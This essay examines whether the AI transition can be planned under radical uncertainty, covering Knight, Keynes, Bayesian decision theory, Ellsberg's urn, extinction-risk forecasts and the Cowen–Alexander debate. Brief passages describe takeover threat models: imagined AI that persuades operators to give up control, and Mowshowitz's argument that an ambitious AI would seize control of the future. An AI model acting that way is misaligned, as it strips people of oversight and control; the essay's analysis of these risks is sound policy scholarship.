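# Radical uncertainty and whether the AI transition can be planned

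## The claim and its four premises

Some economists and commentators argue that nobody can foresee what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will do to economies and societies. They conclude that no comprehensive plan for its arrival can work and that people should deal with its effects as they appear, as earlier generations did with steam engines and aircraft. The argument has older roots in economics. Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (Sunstein, 2024) describes Knightian uncertainty as the case in which people can imagine the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. Friedrich Hayek later argued that planners can never gather the scattered knowledge their plans require. Many critics accept that the future of AI is obscure but still want governments to prepare for AI now or slow it down.

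A government might be deciding whether to redesign its taxes and job protection now for an economy that AI will largely run. Rich countries raise much of their revenue from taxes on wages. If AI takes over most paid work, that revenue will shrink just as more people need support, so there is a case for shifting taxes onto profits and making layoffs slower and more expensive before they begin. But AI may instead make workers more productive and raise demand for them. The new taxes would then fall on investment that was raising wages, and the job protection would also do harm. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in a 2026 podcast of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that employers who find it hard to fire people do not hire new ones. According to the argument from uncertainty, nobody knows which of these economies is coming, so the government should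 wait until it can tell.

### Terms

In this debate, advanced AI usually means something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The AI transition is the period in which AI comes to match or exceed people at most work and society changes in response. Some proposals concern a further stage, superintelligence, in which AI is far more capable than people at nearly everything.

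Proponents usually treat AI as a general-purpose technology: one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power and electricity are the standard cases. The further inventions are the main difficulty for forecasters, because the effect on jobs and wages depends on things that other people have yet to think of. In a July 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that James Watt, in 1765, could not have predicted most of the uses of steam power, and so could not have known whether the steam engine would create more jobs than it destroyed. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* notes that policymakers also cannot tell whether an unimpressive AI tool will lead to a later breakthrough that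 raises the demand for workers.

The argument applies more strongly to some government responses to such a technology than to others. A comprehensive plan is a set of measures that a government fixes in advance to steer the whole transition towards a chosen outcome. For example, a law passed this year might set the tax on AI companies for each stage of automation, guarantee jobs in listed occupations and specify the kinds of AI that firms could build until the transition was over. Few real proposals are this complete, so the case against planning has somewhat less practical force.

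Steering, which is narrower, means using incentives or rules to push a technology towards some uses and away from others before anyone knows its effects. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took a step towards it in May 2026 with an executive order, described in *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (California Governor's Office, 2026). Among other things, the order directs state agencies to recommend changes to incentives that would make AI development for the public good more likely.

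A rule against one specific harm requires much less knowledge. Newsom had earlier signed measures against sexually explicit deepfakes (fabricated images of real people) and scams that use AI-generated robocalls. A legislator can vote for either measure without predicting what employment will look like in 2040.

Adaptation means responding to a technology's effects as they appear instead of restricting it in advance. California has begun to do this too, releasing a report and a database on AI and jobs in June 2026. Ben Hyman, a researcher at the California Policy Lab, pointed to patterns in the Bay Area, in tech-heavy sectors and among college graduates whose work is highly exposed to AI, and wanted the monitoring to continue so that policymakers could respond (California Governor's Office, 2026). Precaution means restricting or slowing a technology before anyone has shown that it causes harm,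 because the harm could be severe. The permanent ban on superintelligence that members of the US Congress proposed in September 2026 is a clear case.

The distinctions matter because an argument against a comprehensive plan does not necessarily apply to a rule against a specific harm. Smith, for example, calls steering "basically impossible" but writes in the same post that AI poses a very severe security threat that people must act on.

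### The argument step by step

Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can foresee the effects of advanced AI.
2. A plan needs that foresight.
3. Where planning fails, responding to effects as they appear does better than restricting the technology in advance.
4. The responses will come in time, and people can correct their mistakes.

Premises 1 and 2 together rule out a comprehensive plan. A government that cannot foresee the effects of AI cannot choose the measures that lead to the outcome it wants, except by luck. Smith applied the same reasoning to steering in an earlier Noahpinion post, *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers* (2023), arguing that an expert panel that chose which lines of AI research to encourage would hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random.

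Even so, premise 2 is open to doubt, because some measures make sense under many futures. Smith proposed one in the same post. If labor's share of national income fell too low, the tax rate on corporate profits would rise automatically and the proceeds would go to cash benefits. A legislature could pass such a rule without knowing whether AI will lower labor's share.

Even if both premises hold, it does not follow that a government should let AI develop freely, because a ban could still be wise when planning fails. The argument also needs Premise 3, that restriction is worse than waiting. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), Bronwyn Howell offers part of a case for this premise, arguing that rules built on managing known risks cannot prevent harms that nobody could know beforehand, so some harm is inevitable while society learns. That is a good reason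 to expect little from detailed safety rules, but a weaker reason to reject a ban on a whole class of systems, which would prevent both known and unknown harms but give up the systems' benefits.

Premise 4 is important because seeing a harm clearly is of little use if it arrives faster than a legislature can act or if nobody can undo it. The premise is also a forecast, though it concerns speed and reversibility, while most AI forecasts concern jobs or growth. Someone who believes that nobody can foresee the effects of AI therefore needs a special reason to be confident that those effects will come slowly enough. Most proponents base their confidence on history, which supports it only to the extent that AI resembles earlier technologies.

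### Who holds what

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wrote in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that "No one can foresee those futures" and that society should "take the plunge" and go ahead with AI. Cowen relies on premise 4 less than the others do. Cowen's main reason for going ahead is that the stable world of recent decades is ending anyway, so society cannot stay as it is. The essay also supports research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals, and Cowen has funded some of it.

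Cochrane's version is the most complete. In the 2024 essay *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax*, which Chand Sooran quotes at length in *Cochrane's Law*, Cochrane writes that nobody has ever foreseen the social and political consequences of a new technology. In Cochrane's account, governments dealt with the dangers of looms, cars and aircraft as they appeared, and "There has always been time to learn". Cochrane asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules that now govern the Boeing 737 without putting an end to air travel in the process. Cochrane cites nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples of the harm done by early restriction, arguing that vague fears deprived the public of large benefits.

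Smith fully accepts premise 1 for economic effects. *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025) describes the question of what a superintelligent AI would bring as seemingly "utterly unknowable". Smith is more cautious about premise 4. The 2023 post concedes that a country could wait and then tax AI or subsidize labor "before things get really dire", but Smith would rather strengthen the welfare state and workers' bargaining power beforehand, because expanding an existing cash benefit is much easier than creating one in a crisis.

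Amar Bhidé, a professor of health policy at Columbia University, argues in *The Boring Truth About AI* (2024) that technologies develop through the efforts of many people with no one directing them, and that law also adapts piecemeal, partly through court rulings in individual cases. Bhidé was also reassured by how slowly AI itself was advancing, having found that language models wasted more time than they saved. Progress since 2024 has made that part of the argument outdated. By September 2026, Axios was reporting major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work from a single new OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra.

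Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, applies Hayek's warnings about overconfident experts to AI in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (2026). His alternative is "permissionless innovation", under which inventors need no prior approval. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, a "mother, may I" approach to policy.

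Others start from much the same uncertainty but reach different conclusions. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia on leave at the AI company Anthropic, rejects premise 4. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), he said that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may give them only a few years, and "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees that disrupting complex social relations has unforeseen consequences, and concludes that the public should guide innovation more closely. Cochrane quotes this passage in the conclusion that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted in *AI, Society, and Democracy*, and argues the opposite: if the consequences are unforeseen, regulators can do nothing about them. Acemoglu and Cochrane therefore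 share premise 1 but disagree about premise 2. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that total uncertainty about AI is no reason to think that things will go well.

These people do not divide neatly into camps. Korinek helped to organize "We Must Act Now", a July 2026 statement by economists that called for steering AI to complement workers, and Acemoglu signed it. Cowen also signed, as Axios noted in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), while Cochrane ridiculed the statement and Smith refused to sign. The Geek Way newsletter's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* offers an alternative text that keeps the call to act now but, on the view that adaptation also requires preparation, replaces steering with building "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively".

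### The proposals in dispute

The measures that proponents oppose, or regard with suspicion, range from economic preparation to outright prohibition. Newsom's order is at the mild end. It directs state agencies to explore severance standards, employment insurance, worker ownership of companies and "universal basic capital", the idea of giving everyone a stake in productive assets. It also gives them 180 days to recommend changes to the state's law on advance notice of layoffs. Cochrane told the Cato Institute that these were old answers in search of a new question, and warned that more job protection would make it harder for people who lose their jobs to find others. His warning applies to severance standards but not to the dashboard and early-warning reports that Newsom also ordered, which provide information that anyone who means to adapt will need.

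In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories went further and signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They concede that it is hard to predict how much automating AI research will speed up progress (text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories thus use a version of premise 1 as their reason for wanting the ability to slow development. Thierer, in City Journal, cites the letter as one of the events that turned AI safety from a subject for specialist conferences into a public panic.

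In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock include Thierer's position among the possible responses to advanced AI but defend a different one, which is close in spirit to the employees' request. Governments would build strong regulatory institutions, give them flexible powers and ensure they get the information they need, without yet restricting anything. Winter and Bullock expect the cost to fall on taxpayers and hardly at all on AI companies. Premises 1 and 2 don't count against this plan, because it is meant to cope with scenarios that nobody has foreseen. A proponent of adaptation could still worry, as Cochrane does about regulators in general, that established companies would capture the new institutions and use them to keep out competitors.

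The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 23, 2026 is at the far end of the range. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also reports calls from both industry and government for a pause in the most advanced development.

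Premises 1 and 2 do little to support the case against a ban of this kind. Its supporters need only believe that the harm could be grave enough to justify forgoing the benefits, which doesn't require a forecast of what superintelligence would do to wages or elections. Opponents have to rely on premises 3 and 4 and, in practice, on their own predictions about how governments will behave. Cochrane holds that the United States can slow its own AI but not China's. Cowen, writing in 2023, saw no prospect of international cooperation. The case against a ban depends on these predictions at least as much as on uncertainty about AI.

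## Risk, Knightian uncertainty and radical uncertainty

Premise 1, that nobody can foresee the effects of advanced AI, is ambiguous because foresight can fail to different degrees. An insurance company faces risk because it cannot tell which houses will burn down next year, but it can estimate from its records roughly how many will. A manufacturer considering a larger factory faces Knightian uncertainty because it can list the possible results but has no such records to estimate how likely each one is. Under radical uncertainty, people cannot even list all the possible results. James Watt, for example, could not have listed all the uses of steam power.

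### Knight's distinction and the source of profit

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, classified probabilities by how people arrive at them. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six on a fair die without throwing it. An insurer can't calculate a building's chance of catching fire this way, but can count the fires among similar buildings. Both are risk in Knight's sense. Neither method works for a manufacturer deciding whether to extend a factory, because too few ventures resemble the extension closely enough for anyone to count how often they succeed. The manufacturer will still estimate the chance of success and judge how far to trust that estimate, but Knight held that nobody can measure the chance that it is wrong.

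Risk and uncertainty differ in degree. No two buildings are exactly alike, and every venture resembles some others, so a statistician can always form a class by relaxing the standard of similarity. One could count how many factory extensions of any sort have been profitable, but Knight found it hard to imagine a manufacturer acting on that figure. Forecasters who treat AI as one more general-purpose technology face the same difficulty, because there have been few such technologies and they differ greatly.

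Knight drew the distinction to explain why profit exists. In the theory of perfect competition, rivals bid the price of a product down to the cost of making it, leaving no profit. Some economists had described profit as the reward for taking risks, but Knight argued that measurable risk is just another cost. He borrowed an example from champagne making, where a fairly constant share of the bottles burst. If 5 in every 100 burst, a maker must fill 100 bottles to sell 95, which adds about 5.3% to the cost of each bottle sold. Every rival has the same cost and charges for it, so nobody profits from it. A maker too small to rely on averages can pool the losses with others through insurance.

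One-off judgments about new products are hard to pool, so someone has to bear the consequences if they are wrong. In Knight's account this is the entrepreneur, who promises workers and lenders a fixed payment and keeps whatever remains. Competition sets wages at what employers in general expect the work to be worth, so an entrepreneur makes a profit if their judgment is better than the market's and a loss if it is worse.

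This gives proponents of adaptation some support, because it puts decisions in the hands of people who bear the losses from their own mistakes. Knight thought responsibility and control were inseparable in a free society. The arrangement works well enough when an AI company spends billions on a product nobody wants, but much less well when the losses fall on people outside the company, who never agreed to bear them.

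### Keynes, Kay and King

Dow (2019) explains in *Risk and uncertainty* that John Maynard Keynes thought uncertainty was the normal condition and quantifiable risk was the special case. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) ranked examples by how uncertain they were. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy was slightly uncertain and the weather was moderately uncertain. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, the obsolescence of a new invention and the place of private wealth-owners in the society of 1970. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about these, and that there was no scientific basis for giving them any probability.

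People must invest despite this uncertainty, and Keynes argued that they do so by making three assumptions. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience suggests, that current prices correctly reflect future prospects, and that the majority is probably better informed than they are. The resulting consensus looks solid but can collapse without warning because it is based on so little knowledge. Investors' agreement about the long-run value of AI companies may be of this kind, and is weak evidence that anyone knows what AI will do.

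In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, replaced the older vocabulary with "resolvable" and "radical" uncertainty. Uncertainty is resolvable if people can remove it by looking something up or can describe it with a known probability distribution. All other uncertainty is radical, including vague questions and badly defined problems. Kay and King add that people often do not know even the kinds of things that might happen. Their category is so wide that it covers both the manufacturer who can list the outcomes and Watt, who could not. For AI policy, it is better to reserve "radical" for Watt's position, because a government can prepare for a listed outcome without knowing its probability.

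Whether a pandemic can usefully be given a probability depends on how specific the question is. In *Radical uncertainty*, an article written during the COVID-19 pandemic, Kay notes that the book had warned of an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, but he thinks it senseless to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. That seems right for a particular city and month. But past pandemics give at least a rough idea of how often to expect one somewhere in the world, and a health ministry that wants to stockpile masks needs only that.

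### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, deny that Knightian uncertainty is a separate condition. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that a belief is as strong as a person's readiness to act on it. Someone who thinks an event has a probability of one in three will bet on it at odds of 2 to 1. This approach doesn't require statistics, so it works even for unique events. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out rules for consistent choice and proved that anyone who follows them acts as if maximizing expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Milton Friedman later wrote that Knight's distinction was not valid, because economists may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

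The objection has force in policy. Suppose that a ban on some class of AI system would lose benefits worth *C* and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise cause losses of *L*. If the catastrophe has probability *p*, the ban is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 1,000 times *C*, a government that rejects the ban acts as though *p* were no higher than 0.1%. Its ministers may say that nobody can know the probability, but a Bayesian will reply that their decision implies an estimate, which they have hidden from scrutiny.

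Knight had already accepted part of the Bayesian argument. He wrote that for a single decision taken in isolation, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person forms an estimate and treats it like any other probability. Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell argued in 1987 that Knight had therefore shared the modern view, which Kay calls a rewriting of history. Knight's text partly supports both sides, since he held that people do make probability judgments about unique events but that these judgments are not objective probabilities. The Bayesian argument shows that a minister can be made to name a number, but not that anyone else has reason to trust it.

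### Ellsberg's urn

Choices do not always reveal a probability, as the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg showed with thought experiments. The best known, from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), involves an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. You choose between bets A and B, and then between bets C and D, on a single ball drawn from the urn.

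| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C, so in each pair they take the bet with the known chance. Suppose they assign the colors probabilities *r*, *b* and *y*. Preferring A to B means that *r* is greater than *b*. Preferring D to C means that *b* + *y* is greater than *r* + *y*. Subtracting *y* from both sides leaves *b* greater than *r*, which contradicts the first result. So no probabilities fit both choices. How much the person values $100 doesn't matter, because every bet has the same two prizes.

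The choices break Savage's sure-thing principle: if two options pay the same amount on a given outcome, the size of that amount should not affect the choice between them. A and B both pay nothing on yellow, while C and D both pay $100 on yellow. The pairs are otherwise identical, so anyone who picks A should also pick C.

The urn proves that some deliberate choices reveal no single probability, but not that the people who make them are right. Ellsberg put the problem informally to leading theorists and found them divided. Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's rules, while Howard Raiffa tended to break them but felt guilty about it. Savage broke his own rules too, and on reflection stood by the choice. The strength of the preference for known chances is also unsettled. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, looked for the odds at which people became indifferent between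 the known and unknown bets, and found the preference only as a secondary phenomenon. Everyone can list the urn's possible colors and prizes, so the case supports Knightian uncertainty but has no bearing on radical uncertainty.

### Choosing without a single probability

The common choices can make sense if the person has a set of probabilities instead of one. The chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, as the table shows, and a cautious person might judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning. That person would make the common choices, preferring A to B because 1/3 is higher than 0, and D to C because 2/3 is higher than 1/3.

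Ramsey argued that a clever bookmaker could exploit such people with a "Dutch book", a series of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone values a ticket that pays $100 on black at $25, the same ticket on yellow at $25, and one on "black or yellow" at $66. The bookmaker buys the two single tickets from them for $50 and sells them the combined ticket for $66. The payouts cancel whatever the color of the ball, so they lose $16.

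But the trick works only on people who would buy and sell a ticket at the same price, and someone with a set of probabilities doesn't have to. If the chance of black could be anywhere from 1/4 to 5/12, a cautious person would pay at most $25 for the ticket but charge at least $42 or so to issue one. The same goes for yellow. The bookmaker would then have to pay more than $83 for the two single tickets, while the combined ticket is worth only about $67, so there is no sure profit to make. The drawback is that a set of probabilities may not settle a decision. If a government's range for the probability of the catastrophe runs from 0.01% to 3%, the 0.1% threshold lies inside it, and the government needs another rule, such as judging each policy by its worst case.

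Another reply is to drop Savage's assumption that people can rank every pair of options. Kay points out that reasonable people decline most bets. They have no view on which horse will win a race years away, and they don't need one. Two options can also be hard to compare without being equally good. If you cannot choose between careers in law and music, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer probably won't decide it, though it would if you had thought the two careers exactly equal. This reply is less useful to governments than to gamblers, because a government that declines to choose between banning a technology and allowing it has in practice allowed it. But when someone chooses between options they cannot rank, a Bayesian cannot infer precise probabilities from the choice.

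The most serious difficulty for the Bayesian is an outcome that nobody has thought of. Probabilities must add up to one over a complete list of possibilities, and Savage's proof assumes such a list. Knight mentioned in passing events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to predict them hardly counts as an error of judgment. A Bayesian can add "something else" to the list and give it a probability of, say, 10%. But expected utility also requires a value for each outcome, and nobody can say whether "something else" would be wonderful or terrible, so any value used in the calculation means very little.

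### Estimates of extinction risk

These disputes became practical once researchers began to quote probabilities that AI would cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a state which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that no available method of estimating extinction risk can supply one. They do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, but in this case past frequencies do not help, because nothing like extinction by AI has happened, and there is no tested theory from which to deduce the figure. That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously.

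Their main evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasting specialists' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them put the risk close to zero. These estimates fall on both sides of the 0.1% threshold in the ban example. The written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, and few participants changed their minds.

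Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record, which would normally show whom to trust, cannot do so for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that he never forecasts below 1%. The two differ on only about 1% of questions, and on those the difference in score is tiny compared with the luck in each result. If the second forecaster's minimum is ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic scoring rule and as 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, two standard measures of accuracy. For a minimum of 1%, that is around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier score.

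The argument is strong against anyone who claims to distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but weaker against larger estimates. By the same formula, roughly ten thousand forecasts scored with the logarithmic rule would be enough to detect a forecaster who never went below 10%, and a large forecasting platform could collect that many. Even then, skill at ordinary questions might not carry over to forecasting extinction, a point Narayanan and Kapoor make separately.

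The *Doom Debates* podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) raises the Bayesian objection, dismissing the essay as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian ideas. That largely misses the point, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can hold such probabilities and deny only that governments should act on them. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), by Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, offers a more practical defense. It argues that stated probabilities let the public see who has been consistently right about AI progress, and that they complement scenario planning. This is persuasive for questions that resolve within a few years, but Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree about those, so the real disagreement is only about extinction and similar catastrophes.

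A reader who commented on the essay found a more damaging problem. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk. Their other recommendation, to choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, does not depend on this claim. They later defended an approach based on resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

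### Three questions about AI

The kind of uncertainty depends on the question, so it is too coarse to call AI as a whole radically uncertain. The best model's score on a standard benchmark in six months is mostly a matter of risk, because the score must lie between 0 and 100%, earlier models show the rate of improvement, and anyone can check how accurate past six-month forecasts were. A sudden advance could still break the trend. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider milestones reasonable to forecast, but warn that forecasters often make a question clear by making it narrow. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined a match by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the figure but thought it of little use for policy, since exam results do not show whether AI will replace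 workers.

Labor's share of national income in 2035 also has known limits, and statisticians have decades of data on it. But the data come from economies in which people did nearly all the work, so they are a good guide if AI changes little but a poor one if firms can automate most jobs. A forecaster can describe both futures but has no sound basis for saying how likely each is, so this is Knightian uncertainty, much like Keynes's question about wealth-owners in 1970. How labor's share might reach any particular figure is even harder to foresee, because the causes may include products and forms of ownership that nobody has invented. This makes Smith's automatic profit tax easier to defend, since it responds to labor's share itself, whatever caused it to change.

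Human extinction caused by AI is a case of radical uncertainty, even though it either happens or does not. Having two known outcomes would make it Knightian uncertainty, but any estimate has to rest on the ways extinction could happen, and nobody has a complete list of them. Participants in the 2022 tournament imagined an AI that talks system operators into giving up control, and another that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold. They could not know how many routes they had missed, or what defenses people would have by then.

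How well a risk of extinction can be estimated depends on its cause. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids fairly well, because they have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate to large ones, and can use physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. An asteroid's path also does not depend on what people decide, unless they try to divert it. The danger from AI depends on human decisions throughout, including how much effort companies put into controlling their systems, which they do partly because customers want products that behave as intended. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that a government therefore has no clear baseline of inaction against which to measure a policy's effect.

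## Tyler Cowen's radical agnosticism and the "safe uncertainty" objection

Cowen's March 2023 essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, applies the argument from uncertainty to human extinction, the outcome that is hardest to estimate. It starts from the premise that American power has kept most living Americans fairly safe all their lives, and that they have never lived through radical technological change. Cowen thinks AI will bring such change, and that the conflicts over Ukraine and Taiwan may end that safety.

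Cowen then argues from history that nobody at the beginning of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow. He thinks people can forecast the short term, though imperfectly, but no one is good at forecasting the medium or long term. He infers that the right answer to predictions of catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He therefore declines to rebut the arguments for extinction one by one.

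Cowen also distrusts long arguments about the subject, because it is easy to describe destruction and very hard to explain how a whole society would hold together alongside advanced AI. Someone who reasons about the future from a blank slate will grow gloomier the longer they go on, whatever the facts are. At some point, he writes, a person's inner Hayekian or Popperian has to stop them.

None of this is yet a reason to go ahead, and Cowen imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answers that the old stability is ending anyway, so nobody can stay on the ground. If people must face radical uncertainty in any case, he argues, they may as well get something for it. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" because AI offers cheap intelligence, help against other threats to human survival, and a longer period of American leadership.

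Cowen expects AI to cause a great deal of disruption. He points out that printing also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, though he would still choose to have it. He supports alignment research and has funded some of it through his grant program, Emergent Ventures, which suggests that he, too, thinks people can usefully prepare for a danger without foreseeing the form it will take.

Two of these steps are weak. Cowen says that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, but that is a long-term forecast, and agnosticism ought to cover benefits as well as disasters. The ease of describing destruction may also reflect more than bias. A city that took centuries to build can burn down in a night, and this asymmetry may make disasters more likely as well as easier to imagine.

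### Alexander's three readings

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accused Cowen of the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", the argument that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance that AI causes extinction at 33%, so he also thought survival more likely than not, but he objected to inferring safety from uncertainty. He looked for a sounder argument behind the inference and tested three candidates on an imaginary case in which astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

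Perhaps Cowen was relying on base rates. Things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so without strong evidence the estimated risk should stay very low. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships, and for AI people can pick whichever one suits them. Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture began, none of which killed everyone, which suggests a risk of roughly 0%. He also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human-like species replaced an older one, which suggests 100%. The second comparison is loose, since no earlier species built its successor on purpose, but it still supports his point that choosing a base rate requires an argument about AI, which Cowen had not offered.

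Or Cowen might have meant that extinction is only one of many possibilities, so it is unlikely. If there are a hundred possibilities, this reasoning gives each a 1% chance. The starship would then pose little danger, because the aliens might instead be missionaries, traders who want uranium, or settlers on their way to Venus. But listing another hundred possibilities would halve the estimated risk to 0.5%, even if we had learned nothing more about the ship.

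The last candidate is a rule that people should treat anything unproven as having no chance of happening. Alexander compares it to doctors saying, early in the COVID-19 outbreak, that there was no evidence the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, so there was no evidence that it didn't spread either.

The last reading fits Cowen worst, because he calls extinction a distant possibility, not an impossible one. The second fits best, because he writes that every future anyone might imagine is distant, and that people should not be impressed merely because extinction is as likely as the others. Alexander complains that "distant" could mean 1% or 33%, and that Cowen avoids scrutiny by not saying which.

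The accusation is only partly fair. Cowen does not conclude that everything will be fine, and he has a separate reason for going ahead, which is the end of the old stability. Alexander quotes the essay at length but omits that passage, skipping from Cowen's remarks about distant possibilities to his call to take the plunge. His reply is therefore a strong objection to Cowen's agnosticism but barely addresses his case for proceeding.

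### Counting outcomes

Alexander objects to counting scenarios because they are not equally detailed or equally likely. Even if someone knows nothing about what advanced AI will do, and so treats every outcome on a list as equally likely, the chance of extinction they calculate depends entirely on how they draw up the list.

| List of outcomes | Number of outcomes | Number that are extinction | Chance of extinction |
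|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, survival | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Extinction, a worse life, a better life | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Extinction, 99 kinds of survival | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 40 routes to extinction, 60 kinds of survival | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The person who wrote the third list knows no more about AI than the person who wrote the first. Assigning equal chances makes sense for a die because its faces are physically alike, but possible futures with AI have no comparable similarity. Under radical uncertainty, the method fails at an even earlier step because nobody can list all the possibilities.

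Cowen's claim that all the possibilities are distant is true of any long list of detailed scenarios, but it does not show how likely extinction is. In a lottery with 100 tickets, each ticket has only a 1% chance of being drawn, but if 40 of them lead to extinction, the risk of extinction is 40%. To show that extinction is unlikely, Cowen would have to show that few scenarios end that way, and he declines to have that kind of argument.

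Alexander's argument has the same problem. He holds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%, and that any other figure needs a specific case behind it. This turns the first row of the table into a general rule. Someone who knows nothing about bloxors would have to give 50% each to the statements that all bloxors are red, that all are blue and that all are green. Those probabilities add up to 150%, although at most one of the statements can be true. If Alexander answers that anyone who understands colors is not totally uncertain, then nobody is totally uncertain about extinction either, and the rule does not apply to it.

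His own 33% does not depend on the rule, since he says he reached it by thinking about the question for a long time. Someone who really had no information would do better to give a range from 0 to 100%, like the cautious bettor facing Ellsberg's urn. A range that wide justifies neither going ahead nor stopping.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, replied to Cowen's essay almost line by line and gave a reason, which the counting lacks, to think that a large share of scenarios end badly. He argues that people shape the Earth to suit themselves because nothing on it is more intelligent than they are. AI that is smarter and faster than people, and that anyone can copy, would change this. Somebody will give such a system an ambitious goal, and taking control of the future is a good way to achieve almost any ambitious goal. Few goals would leave much that people value. Mowshowitz regards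 this conclusion as robust because it does not depend on any particular chain of events. Similarly, someone watching the first humans use fire could have predicted that they would dominate other animals, without foreseeing cities. He agreed with Cowen about nearly every earlier technology, and even about GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

This is a better answer to Cowen than a bare percentage because it concerns the whole class of bad outcomes, not one story among many, though the step where people lose control of the system is open to dispute. Mowshowitz also supports it by arguing that under true agnosticism one should consider most possible minds, or most possible arrangements of matter, and that most of them would be bad for humans. But companies train AI systems to do what people want rather than picking them at random from all possible minds, so the main question is how well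 that training works.

### Is there a stable option?

Cowen's essay is strongest where he argues that the old stability is ending anyway, because there he compares risks instead of denying them. A country that gives up advanced AI still faces wars and pandemics, perhaps with fewer means of dealing with them. It may also face a rival that did not give it up. Some arguments for stopping AI wrongly compare a risky future with AI to a safe present.

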